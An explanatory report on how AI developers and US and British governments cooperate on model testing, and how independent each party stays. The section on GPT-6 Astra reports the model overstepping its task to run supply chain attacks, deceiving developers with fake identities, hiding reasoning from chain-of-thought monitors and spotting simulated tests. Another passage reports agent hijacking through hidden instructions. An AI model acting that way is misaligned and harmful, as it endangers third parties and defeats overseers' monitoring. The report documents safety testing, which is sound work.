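# Cooperation between AI developers and governments on public welfare, and the independence of each side

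## Why do AI developers and governments cooperate, and what does independence mean here?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have shared those models and the knowledge behind them with governments. These companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and most of them let government laboratories test new models before release. Developers and governments give similar reasons for cooperating: to keep AI from helping attackers, to prevent accidents, and to spread its benefits in health, science and public services. A developer that works this closely with a state may end up taking its orders, and the state may end up adopting developers' view of what the rules should be if it relies on them for expertise.

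In the United States the cooperation began with promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Biden brought the companies to the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other, governments, civil society and academics. They would protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and help outsiders report flaws. They would mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, research harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

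The fact sheet includes no penalty for a company that breaks a promise and no inspector to check. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. More than three years later, binding federal rules were still only draft bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

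### What each party has that the others lack

Developers have the models and the engineers who know how they work. Finished products have safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider who buys access learns little about what the underlying model could do. Testers need more than that, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body founded in 2023, gets access to models before launch. Its staff spent five months on a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company with sensitive research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the OpenAI model GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The institute ran the test without the usual safeguards or human defenders on the network, so the result measures raw ability and does not show how an attack on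 a well-defended company would go.

Governments know about threats that they cannot make public. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then determines which models cross a threshold. No developer could build the same test alone, because no developer sees all the intelligence behind it. Governments also have the legal authority to prosecute attackers and to order federal agencies to fix their systems. And they have a claim to decide for the public, since voters can remove them.

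The main US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government had renamed CAISSI by November 2026. It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or examine a developer's safety practices without being part of any government. They bring methods, specialised staff and a reputation that depends on candour, but they have no legal power to demand anything. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that developers can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

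Academic researchers are often the ones who notice that common tests measure the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the final booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A tester finds such mistakes only by reading every step. Academics can develop methods like this publicly, but they rarely have early access to the models that matter most.

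### Where the goals meet and where they part

Shared welfare goals are outcomes for the public that a developer and a state both say they want. Defence against cyberattack is the clearest case. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including, where appropriate, the most advanced models. A hospital gets protection it could not afford to build, the state has fewer emergencies, and the developer gains users and avoids blame for an attack.

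Other aims conflict, some within the same document. The order's aims include security, "global AI dominance" and an industry free of burdensome regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI is framed both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. A government that holds both views wants a dangerous model examined, but also wants to have it quickly, ahead of foreign rivals. Developers have their own reasons to hurry, because a month of testing delays sales by a month.

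Anthropic and the Pentagon have already come into open dispute over military uses of AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. The designation bars Anthropic from specified government work. But a government seldom acts as a single partner with a single aim. Anthropic was still cooperating with another part of the government that spring, when it renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI.

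Politicians also want to win elections. In the same December newsletter, Hashim and colleagues pointed to a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, and to a forecast that AI-related campaign money in 2028 will far exceed that of the midterms. An administration could be strict with developers to gain votes or lenient to gain donations, and neither motive has much to do with whether a given model is safe.

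### Five powers that make an organisation independent

Organisational independence is an organisation's actual power to run its own affairs within an arrangement and to leave it without ruinous penalty. It consists of the powers to decide, publish, choose partners, refuse and leave. The same powers apply to developers, government testers and outside evaluators, though each can lose them to a different party.

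The power to decide covers a developer's choice of when to release a model and a tester's choice of what to test and what counts as dangerous. Executive Order 14409 leaves the release decision with the developer, at least on paper, because it authorises no mandatory licence or permit. It gives the NSA the judgement about danger. An agency can have too much of this power as well as too little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

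A tester that cannot publish its findings can still give advice, but the public cannot check that advice or find out whether anyone followed it. The public also cannot check the terms of cooperation if they are unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) observed in October that the administration had not released the framework it built under the order, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered.

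Early access to a powerful AI model can be very valuable, so it matters who chooses the first users. Anthropic used to pick them for its most capable cybersecurity model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The order invites developers to "collaborate" with the government in selecting such trusted partners. In July 2026, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had started to dictate the choice. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described this change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports a White House official's reply that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The claim rests on two anonymous sources, and the official's reply does not fully address it,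 since a government can pick a model's first users without formally approving its release.

Refusing and leaving are harder to judge, because the freedom to do either depends on what a party would lose. Anthropic was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and it did, but whether it was independent depends on how much damage the designation could do. Exclusion from a whole market may go beyond the ordinary business risk of losing a contract. Leaving can also hurt one side more than the other. A developer that drops an outside evaluator loses some credibility, while an evaluator that leaves a developer loses what it exists to study.

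### Independence on paper and in practice

Political scientists have studied this problem for decades in the agencies that regulate banks, telephone networks and competition. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) describe an independent organisation as one that forms its own preferences and can act on them without outside constraint. They treat both as matters of degree, since every public body depends on its surroundings to some extent.

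An agency's formal independence is set out in its statute, while its de facto independence is the autonomy it has in daily work. Gilardi's index of formal independence scores the rules on the agency's leaders (how long they serve, who appoints them and who can dismiss them), its relations with elected politicians, its budget and staffing, and its powers to make rules, monitor and punish. Maggetti measures de facto independence by how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency is in contact with either, who influences its budget, and how far outsiders shape its decisions. He scores independence from politicians and from the regulated industry separately.

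*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* defines political independence even more strictly, requiring officials to make daily decisions without interference from politicians or regard for what they would prefer. By this definition, a tester who softens a report because she guesses the White House would like it has lost some independence, even if nobody contacted her.

One might expect strong statutes to produce independent agencies. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, examined the relation and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for the real thing. Gilardi and Maggetti plot 16 European regulators by their formal independence and their actual independence from politicians, and fit a line through them:

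de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The slope is positive, but its standard error of 0.43 is larger than the slope, and formal independence accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong statutes but little actual independence. Sixteen agencies are too few to prove that statutes make no difference, but they do show that one cannot tell from a statute alone whether an agency is independent.

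Other conditions were associated with actual independence. Older agencies were more independent of politicians, as were formally independent agencies in countries with several veto players (bodies that can each block a policy change). Regulators active in European networks of their peers were more independent of industry, perhaps because they had other sources of expertise and potential allies. Across the sample, neither politicians nor industry systematically controlled the regulators.

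The comparison is not encouraging for CAISSI, which is about three years old and in May 2026 still had no permanent legal standing. But CAISSI does testing with voluntary partners and cannot punish anyone, so findings about European regulators apply to it only loosely. Independence also does not guarantee good work. Gilardi and Maggetti point to Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent both formally and in practice, had more than 2,500 staff, and still drew public blame for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

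The word "voluntary" can likewise refer to what the text provides or to what happens in practice. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing power, yet Conner calls the system that grew out of it "de facto" licensing. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot measure how far practice has moved from the order's text.

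### From pledge to state control

Arrangements between developers and states differ mainly in what happens when a developer says no.

| Arrangement | What the developer gives | Cost of saying no | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A public promise | Bad publicity | Commitments of July 2023 |
| Testing agreement | Early access to models | Loss of the tester's findings and goodwill | CAISI's agreements with developers |
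| Procurement contract | Use of its models, on agreed terms | Loss of the sale, sometimes much more | Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Binding law | Compliance with public rules | Legal penalties or a blocked release | Three bills before Congress, December 2026 |
| State control | The decisions themselves | No lawful way to refuse | No current example |

There are no sharp boundaries between the rows, and binding law alone covers a wide range. Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

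The US has tried most of these arrangements within three and a half years:

- 2023: Seven companies in July, and eight more in September, make the voluntary commitments. Britain and the US each found a testing institute.
- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic begin evaluation partnerships with the US institute.
- June 2025: The Trump administration renames the institute CAISI.
- March 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
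- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign agreements, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- August 2026: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported.
- 29 September 2026: Six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord).
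- 3 December 2026: Officials and signatories set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*: external auditors by 31 December, and board reviews, as an aim, by 31 January 2027.

### Four positions

Observers disagree about which loss of independence to fear most. Supporters of the testing agreements, including Chris Fall, who ran CAISI when it signed the newest ones, say partnership is necessary because the state cannot examine models without access to them. Critics say partnership can lead to regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns policy against the public interest, and some told the Associated Press that CAISSI might tone down its findings in deference to the companies. Sponsors of the three bills want elected governments, rather than vendors, to make the final decision on whether a dangerous model is released. Opponents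 of central regulation consider private governance safer because a single regulator can impose one mistake on everyone. Executive Order 14409 partly reflects this view, since it rules out mandatory licences but keeps the government's testers involved.

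## How does a government testing agreement work, and who keeps which decision?

A government testing agreement gives a state laboratory access to a developer's model, usually before release, and the developer gets the laboratory's findings in return. The developer still decides whether to release the model. Taking part is voluntary in the United States and Britain, while the European Union's AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and test models themselves.

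### The American agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a document stating what two parties intend to do. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* sets out the main terms. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Both sides would research how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

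The two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. By the end of that year, according to UK AISI's record of its work, they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. When CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST announced that the earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements. The new versions reflect directions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan.

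The stated purpose also changed. In 2024 NIST presented the agreements as research on AI safety. In 2026 it still mentioned voluntary product improvements, but added that the government should understand AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". A government that tests every leading American model before release learns early how strong its own industry is, which is useful for defence planning and trade policy as well as safety.

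### What happens in a test

First the developer gives CAISI a version of the model, frequently one with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Test results from such a version are closer to what a thief could do with a stolen copy than to what an ordinary customer could get the released product to do.

CAISI's staff then run their tests, sometimes with evaluators from other parts of government. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on the evaluations. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, where a weapons specialist can compare a model's answers with secret information that the developer's staff aren't cleared to see. As a result, the developer may not learn everything the government has found out about its model.

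Testing can continue after release, and CAISI can combine it with research. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, so developers do hand over their models. NIST did not name those models or say how many evaluations led a developer to change something, so the count doesn't measure how much difference the tests make.

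Testing a model without safeguards is itself risky. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing on a cyber challenge took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of 122 runs.

### Three British memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which contains UK AISI, has signed broader documents with three developers. DSIT signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. All three combine safety research with plans for public services and economic growth.

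| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI, and possible joint research | Priority technical access to frontier models for UK AISI, joint research, and information on signs of accelerating progress |
| Public services | Exploring AI tools that help people find government information and services | Looking for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Exploring a version of its Gemini model for departments, and seeking to develop one based on England's national curriculum |
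| Investment and growth | Exploring support for start-ups and universities, and secure supply chains for AI | Exploring a part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for AI data centres | Help in launching automated laboratories, and priority access to its scientific tools for British researchers |
| Legally binding? | No | No | No. It runs for 36 months and creates no financial commitments |

Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to promise priority access to its frontier models. OpenAI's section on safety mostly lists things the collaboration "may include". But UK AISI's testing did not depend on these documents. The institute had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024, a year before Anthropic signed, and in May 2026 it started a separate collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

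The memoranda are not binding, so neither side could go to court if the other ignored them. They also leave the government free to buy from any supplier. The Google DeepMind text is the most explicit on this point, stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for government work.

That rule does not remove every advantage. DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum. A company that has already explored such tools with officials may know what the department wants better than rival bidders do, though the selection is not evidence of favouritism.

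None of the investment reported around the memorandum was one of its terms. Google had committed £5 billion to Britain earlier in 2025, before it signed the memorandum (Fortune, 2025). When DSIT (2025) announced the Google DeepMind partnership, it also claimed that a US-UK technology deal had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. Still, DSIT wants developers' investment and products while its own institute looks for faults in their models.

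### Who decides what

The published terms specify who makes some of the decisions in a test, but not all. For the others, the best evidence is what developers and governments have done.

| Decision | Who holds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Mainly the government tester | UK AISI designed a new test for GPT-6 Astra |
| How deep the access goes | The developer | Developers "frequently" remove safeguards for CAISI, but no published term obliges them to |
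| Who owns the results | No published rule | Developers use the findings in their own safety documents, and governments use them to brief ministers and warn the public |
| Who may publish | Both have done so | The published terms do not mention a veto for either side. Classified results stay secret |
| Who may delay a release | The developer | Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release under these agreements |
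| Who may end the agreement | Either side in Britain. Participation is voluntary in the US, but NIST has announced no notice period | The British memoranda are not binding |

A tester's freedom to choose its tests is worth less if it has too little access or time to run them. The developer decides when to hand over a model and when to launch it, and therefore how many days the tester gets. This lets the developer shorten an inconvenient investigation without objecting to it. Developers can also restrict a private evaluator's access, but a government tester has the advantage of reporting to ministers and security agencies, which a developer would have trouble ignoring.

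### GPT-6 Astra from hand-over to release

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is one of the few government tests that outsiders can follow from beginning to end. The OpenAI model reached its first customers in September 2026. OpenAI gave it to the institute before release and switched off the model's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking.

UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. Other models had recently attacked real open-source projects during security tests, so the institute built an evaluation around those cases. Each run gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra could keep working on the permitted target, or it could go online and try a supply chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people use. The internet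 was simulated, and other language models wrote the responses to everything Astra did, so no real project or person was at risk.

Astra attacked in a substantial minority of runs. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and contributed useful code to win their trust before trying to add malicious code. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply, even when it had recognised it as automatic.

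OpenAI summarised these findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published on 3 September, the day the rollout began. According to the summary, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days later. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). That is more than double the 12% in OpenAI's summary (60 of 499), so the two figures probably come from different versions of the test.

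UK AISI's comparison with the older models matters more than the exact rate. In its system card, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's tests supported this. On exceptionally hard hacking problems, Sol attacked a decoy outside the task in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. This result and UK AISI's can both be true, since a model may respect one boundary and cross another. But readers on launch day saw OpenAI's favourable comparison with Sol, while the summary of UK AISI's test gave no figures for older models. UK AISI may not have finished its comparison by then, but the public learned of it only because the institute could publish its own findings.

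#### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI published the findings and went ahead with the release. It kept the classifiers on for customers and added a system that monitors for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI attributed this system to its experience of using Astra internally, so it isn't clear that the British test changed any safeguard. The company also made the main risk judgement itself. After its own investigation, it placed Astra at "Critical", the level that requires its strongest cyber safeguards under its rules.

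OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and UK AISI had also tested two abilities that could affect how well this works. It found that Astra could do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. On competition mathematics, Astra could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that would take under 4 minutes. Astra was also better at controlling what its written reasoning contained, following an instruction about the form of that reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

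Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. UK AISI did not have time to finish testing whether Astra could escape monitoring during longer tasks, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but released it because other tests had made the company confident that the model would respect restrictions. Under the agreements, this was OpenAI's decision, and the institute could not demand another two weeks for testing.

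The findings have a serious limitation because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think nothing was real, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI replied that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking. It considered similar behaviour possible outside a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

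#### A later model and an earlier warning to ministers

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had also been on the market for about two weeks when UK AISI publicly reported that the model had solved the institute's Zero Energy test, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the product on sale had stricter protections and required extra security checks for wider access.

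The state still benefited from the test. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyberattacks, used the results to urge them to fix software flaws within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they could not protect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A test can therefore protect the public without delaying a release, provided defenders hear about the danger in time. Two weeks is a long wait if attackers can already use the model, though the safeguards on the released version make it harder for them to do so.

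### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

The clearest documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. In July 2025 a CAISI team that had received early access to the product looked for ways to attack the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first the team thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block the attack.

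The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the case as an example of quick feedback that helped the company resolve vulnerabilities.

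CAISI contributed expertise in both conventional software security and AI. Someone who knew only software security might have dismissed the two flaws, and someone who knew only AI might not have found them. Early access helped the team understand how the system worked, but the team found the flaws by attacking a product that was already on sale. This is a good reason for agreements to cover models after launch as well.

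OpenAI also reported stronger safeguards against biological misuse after working with government testers who tried to get around them. In Britain, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan claimed in December 2025 that working directly with developers meant finding and fixing vulnerabilities before wide use. UK AISI's figures are consistent with that. Its testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safety rules on many kinds of request) for earlier models and several hours for later ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

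The increase doesn't prove that government testing caused the improvement, since developers also run their own tests and have commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks. The accounts of successful fixes come from the developers and governments that took part, and both benefit from presenting the cooperation as a success. The ChatGPT Agent case is stronger evidence than the general claims, because OpenAI described specific flaws in its own product and gave the attack's success rate, details that a developer has little reason to invent.

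By July 2026, UK AISI had expanded its work beyond finished products, and its staff were attacking the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own models. Customers and most outside researchers could not see faults in these monitors, so testers need the developer to give them access before they can find any.

### The framework that the public cannot read

In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework covering advanced models' hacking abilities. It is much harder to examine than the British tests because, as Conner noted, the administration had still not published it in October.

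Testers have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. The tests may also draw on intelligence about foreign hackers or on unrepaired weaknesses. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, because a model may be trained on them and score well from memory. UK AISI raised that possibility about its own mathematics result for Astra.

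These reasons apply much less to the rules around the tests. Publishing which kinds of model the framework covers, how long the government may keep a model before release, and how a developer can dispute a finding would not help anyone attack a hospital. If these rules are secret, voters cannot judge whether the government tests thoroughly or treats some companies more leniently than others, and a smaller developer that has not yet joined cannot tell what joining would require. A developer already in the framework may be unable to explain in public why it objects to a classified finding.

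Secrecy can also hide weak tests. UK AISI published its method for Astra along with the rates and the main reason to doubt them, so other researchers can debate whether a simulated internet is a fair test. Nobody outside the government and its partners can similarly debate the threshold that the NSA director both sets and applies.

The British practice is only a partial answer, because UK AISI chooses what it publishes and readers can't know what it left out. But it has reported alarming results about named models while withholding enough detail that the reports are not instructions for an attack. The White House could likewise publish the framework's rules and a summary of results for each released model, while keeping the test questions and the intelligence behind them classified.

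## Are the government's own testers independent?

CAISI has little independence from the White House, which forced out one CAISI director within days and, according to unnamed officials, stopped the center's public reports. UK AISI has a bigger budget and still publishes results that developers would rather not see. But the leading models it tests come from American companies, and in September 2026 the US government asked two of those companies to hold back new models until American agencies had examined them. Developers also have influence over both bodies, because neither can test an unreleased model without their help.

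### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. He held the job for four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The White House asked him to resign during the administration's open dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

Burns's removal is well documented, but the motive is less certain. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. A Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that some unnamed officials attributed the request to the feud with Anthropic.

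There is a reasonable case for keeping a developer's former employee out of this job. Burns would have judged the models of his old employer and its rivals, and he might have had friends at that employer or shares in it. Conflict-of-interest rules usually deal with this by making an official sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. If the White House wanted a stricter rule, it could have applied it before he started. His removal after four days, in the middle of a feud, gives later directors reason to fear losing the post over a link to a company that is out of favour. Even if Burns was the wrong choice, that fear gives them a reason to consider what the White House would like to hear.

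His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked for years at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned after three months, and the administration did not disclose why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to argue with a developer over access, or with the White House over a report.

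CAISI would score badly on the parts of Gilardi's index of formal independence that cover leaders' terms and dismissal.

### From setting priorities to stopping publication

Elected leaders are entitled to tell an agency what to study. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the new centre to evaluate American and "adversary" systems. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* also cites an earlier Wired report that managers had told the institute's staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models. Voters who dislike these priorities can elect someone else, but they can do little about findings they never see.

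The Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. President Trump had signed the order days earlier. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

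The same unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. There are also public signs that the centre was losing influence. A national security memo the White House published that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. NDTV noted that CAISI was also missing from Gold Eagle, a White House programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, although CAISI's parent department took part.

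CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies. As a civilian body, it had been able to share findings with the public and researchers, but analysts told the Journal this would probably end if security agencies took more control. It had published assessments of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The halt also covered these reports, although a general comparison of Chinese and American models is of little use to an attacker.

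CAISI's halt in publishing reports was meant to last only while officials implemented the order. The White House completed the testing framework in August, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. Three months later, the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing them.

NIST had shelved a report on an AI test before. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them malfunction. They also found weaknesses in a federal standard for evaluating AI safety. NIST finished its report near the end of President Biden's term, but did not release it after Trump took office. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) attributes this to a possible clash with the new administration's policies. If that is right, pressure on what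 NIST publishes about AI began before Cairncross's instruction.

### OpenAI's support for its own tester

OpenAI told administration officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. By August it had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, were the ones who warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, no matter which agency was in charge.

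OpenAI had good reasons to defend CAISI. The centre had worked with it since the Biden administration, had found real flaws in its products and could not block a release. Security agencies were less familiar, and analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that national security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. OpenAI's support may therefore have served both the public and the company. It also puts CAISI in an awkward position, because officials who need a developer's help to get a budget have a reason not to annoy it.

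CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, while the Associated Press puts UK AISI's at roughly $80 million.

A tester with this little money has trouble doing its own work. UK AISI's staff spent five months on the Zero Energy test alone. A centre that can't spare five months will rely more on existing tests, and the developer probably has many of those and knows how its model does on them. Running an AI agent through long tasks many times also takes a lot of computing power, which the developer can supply for free. If a result looks strange, the tester may need the developer's engineers to explain it. The tester will also lose some of its best people to companies that pay far more.

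Each of these favours gives the developer some say over what the tester examines, and the developer can withdraw it without breaking any agreement. This is an inference from the size of the budget, and none of the reporting on CAISSI describes a developer using its help as leverage. More funding would reduce this risk, but it would not protect CAISSI from pressure by the politicians who provide it.

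The centre's purpose is also less clear than it was. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms to check their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government, unlike a private firm, can combine test results with secret intelligence, but this also strengthens the case for moving the work to security agencies, where the public would see even less of it.

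### A line to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises the report, which relied on an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce Department official. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre. The White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

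Four weeks later the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Both accounts therefore rest on unnamed people, but one draws on serving officials and the other on former ones, and they agree that control was moving to the White House. If control moves informally rather than through a published transfer, no document records who may give CAISSI instructions, and Congress can't easily find out who gave one.

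#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, five days after the signing of the Accord. It coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

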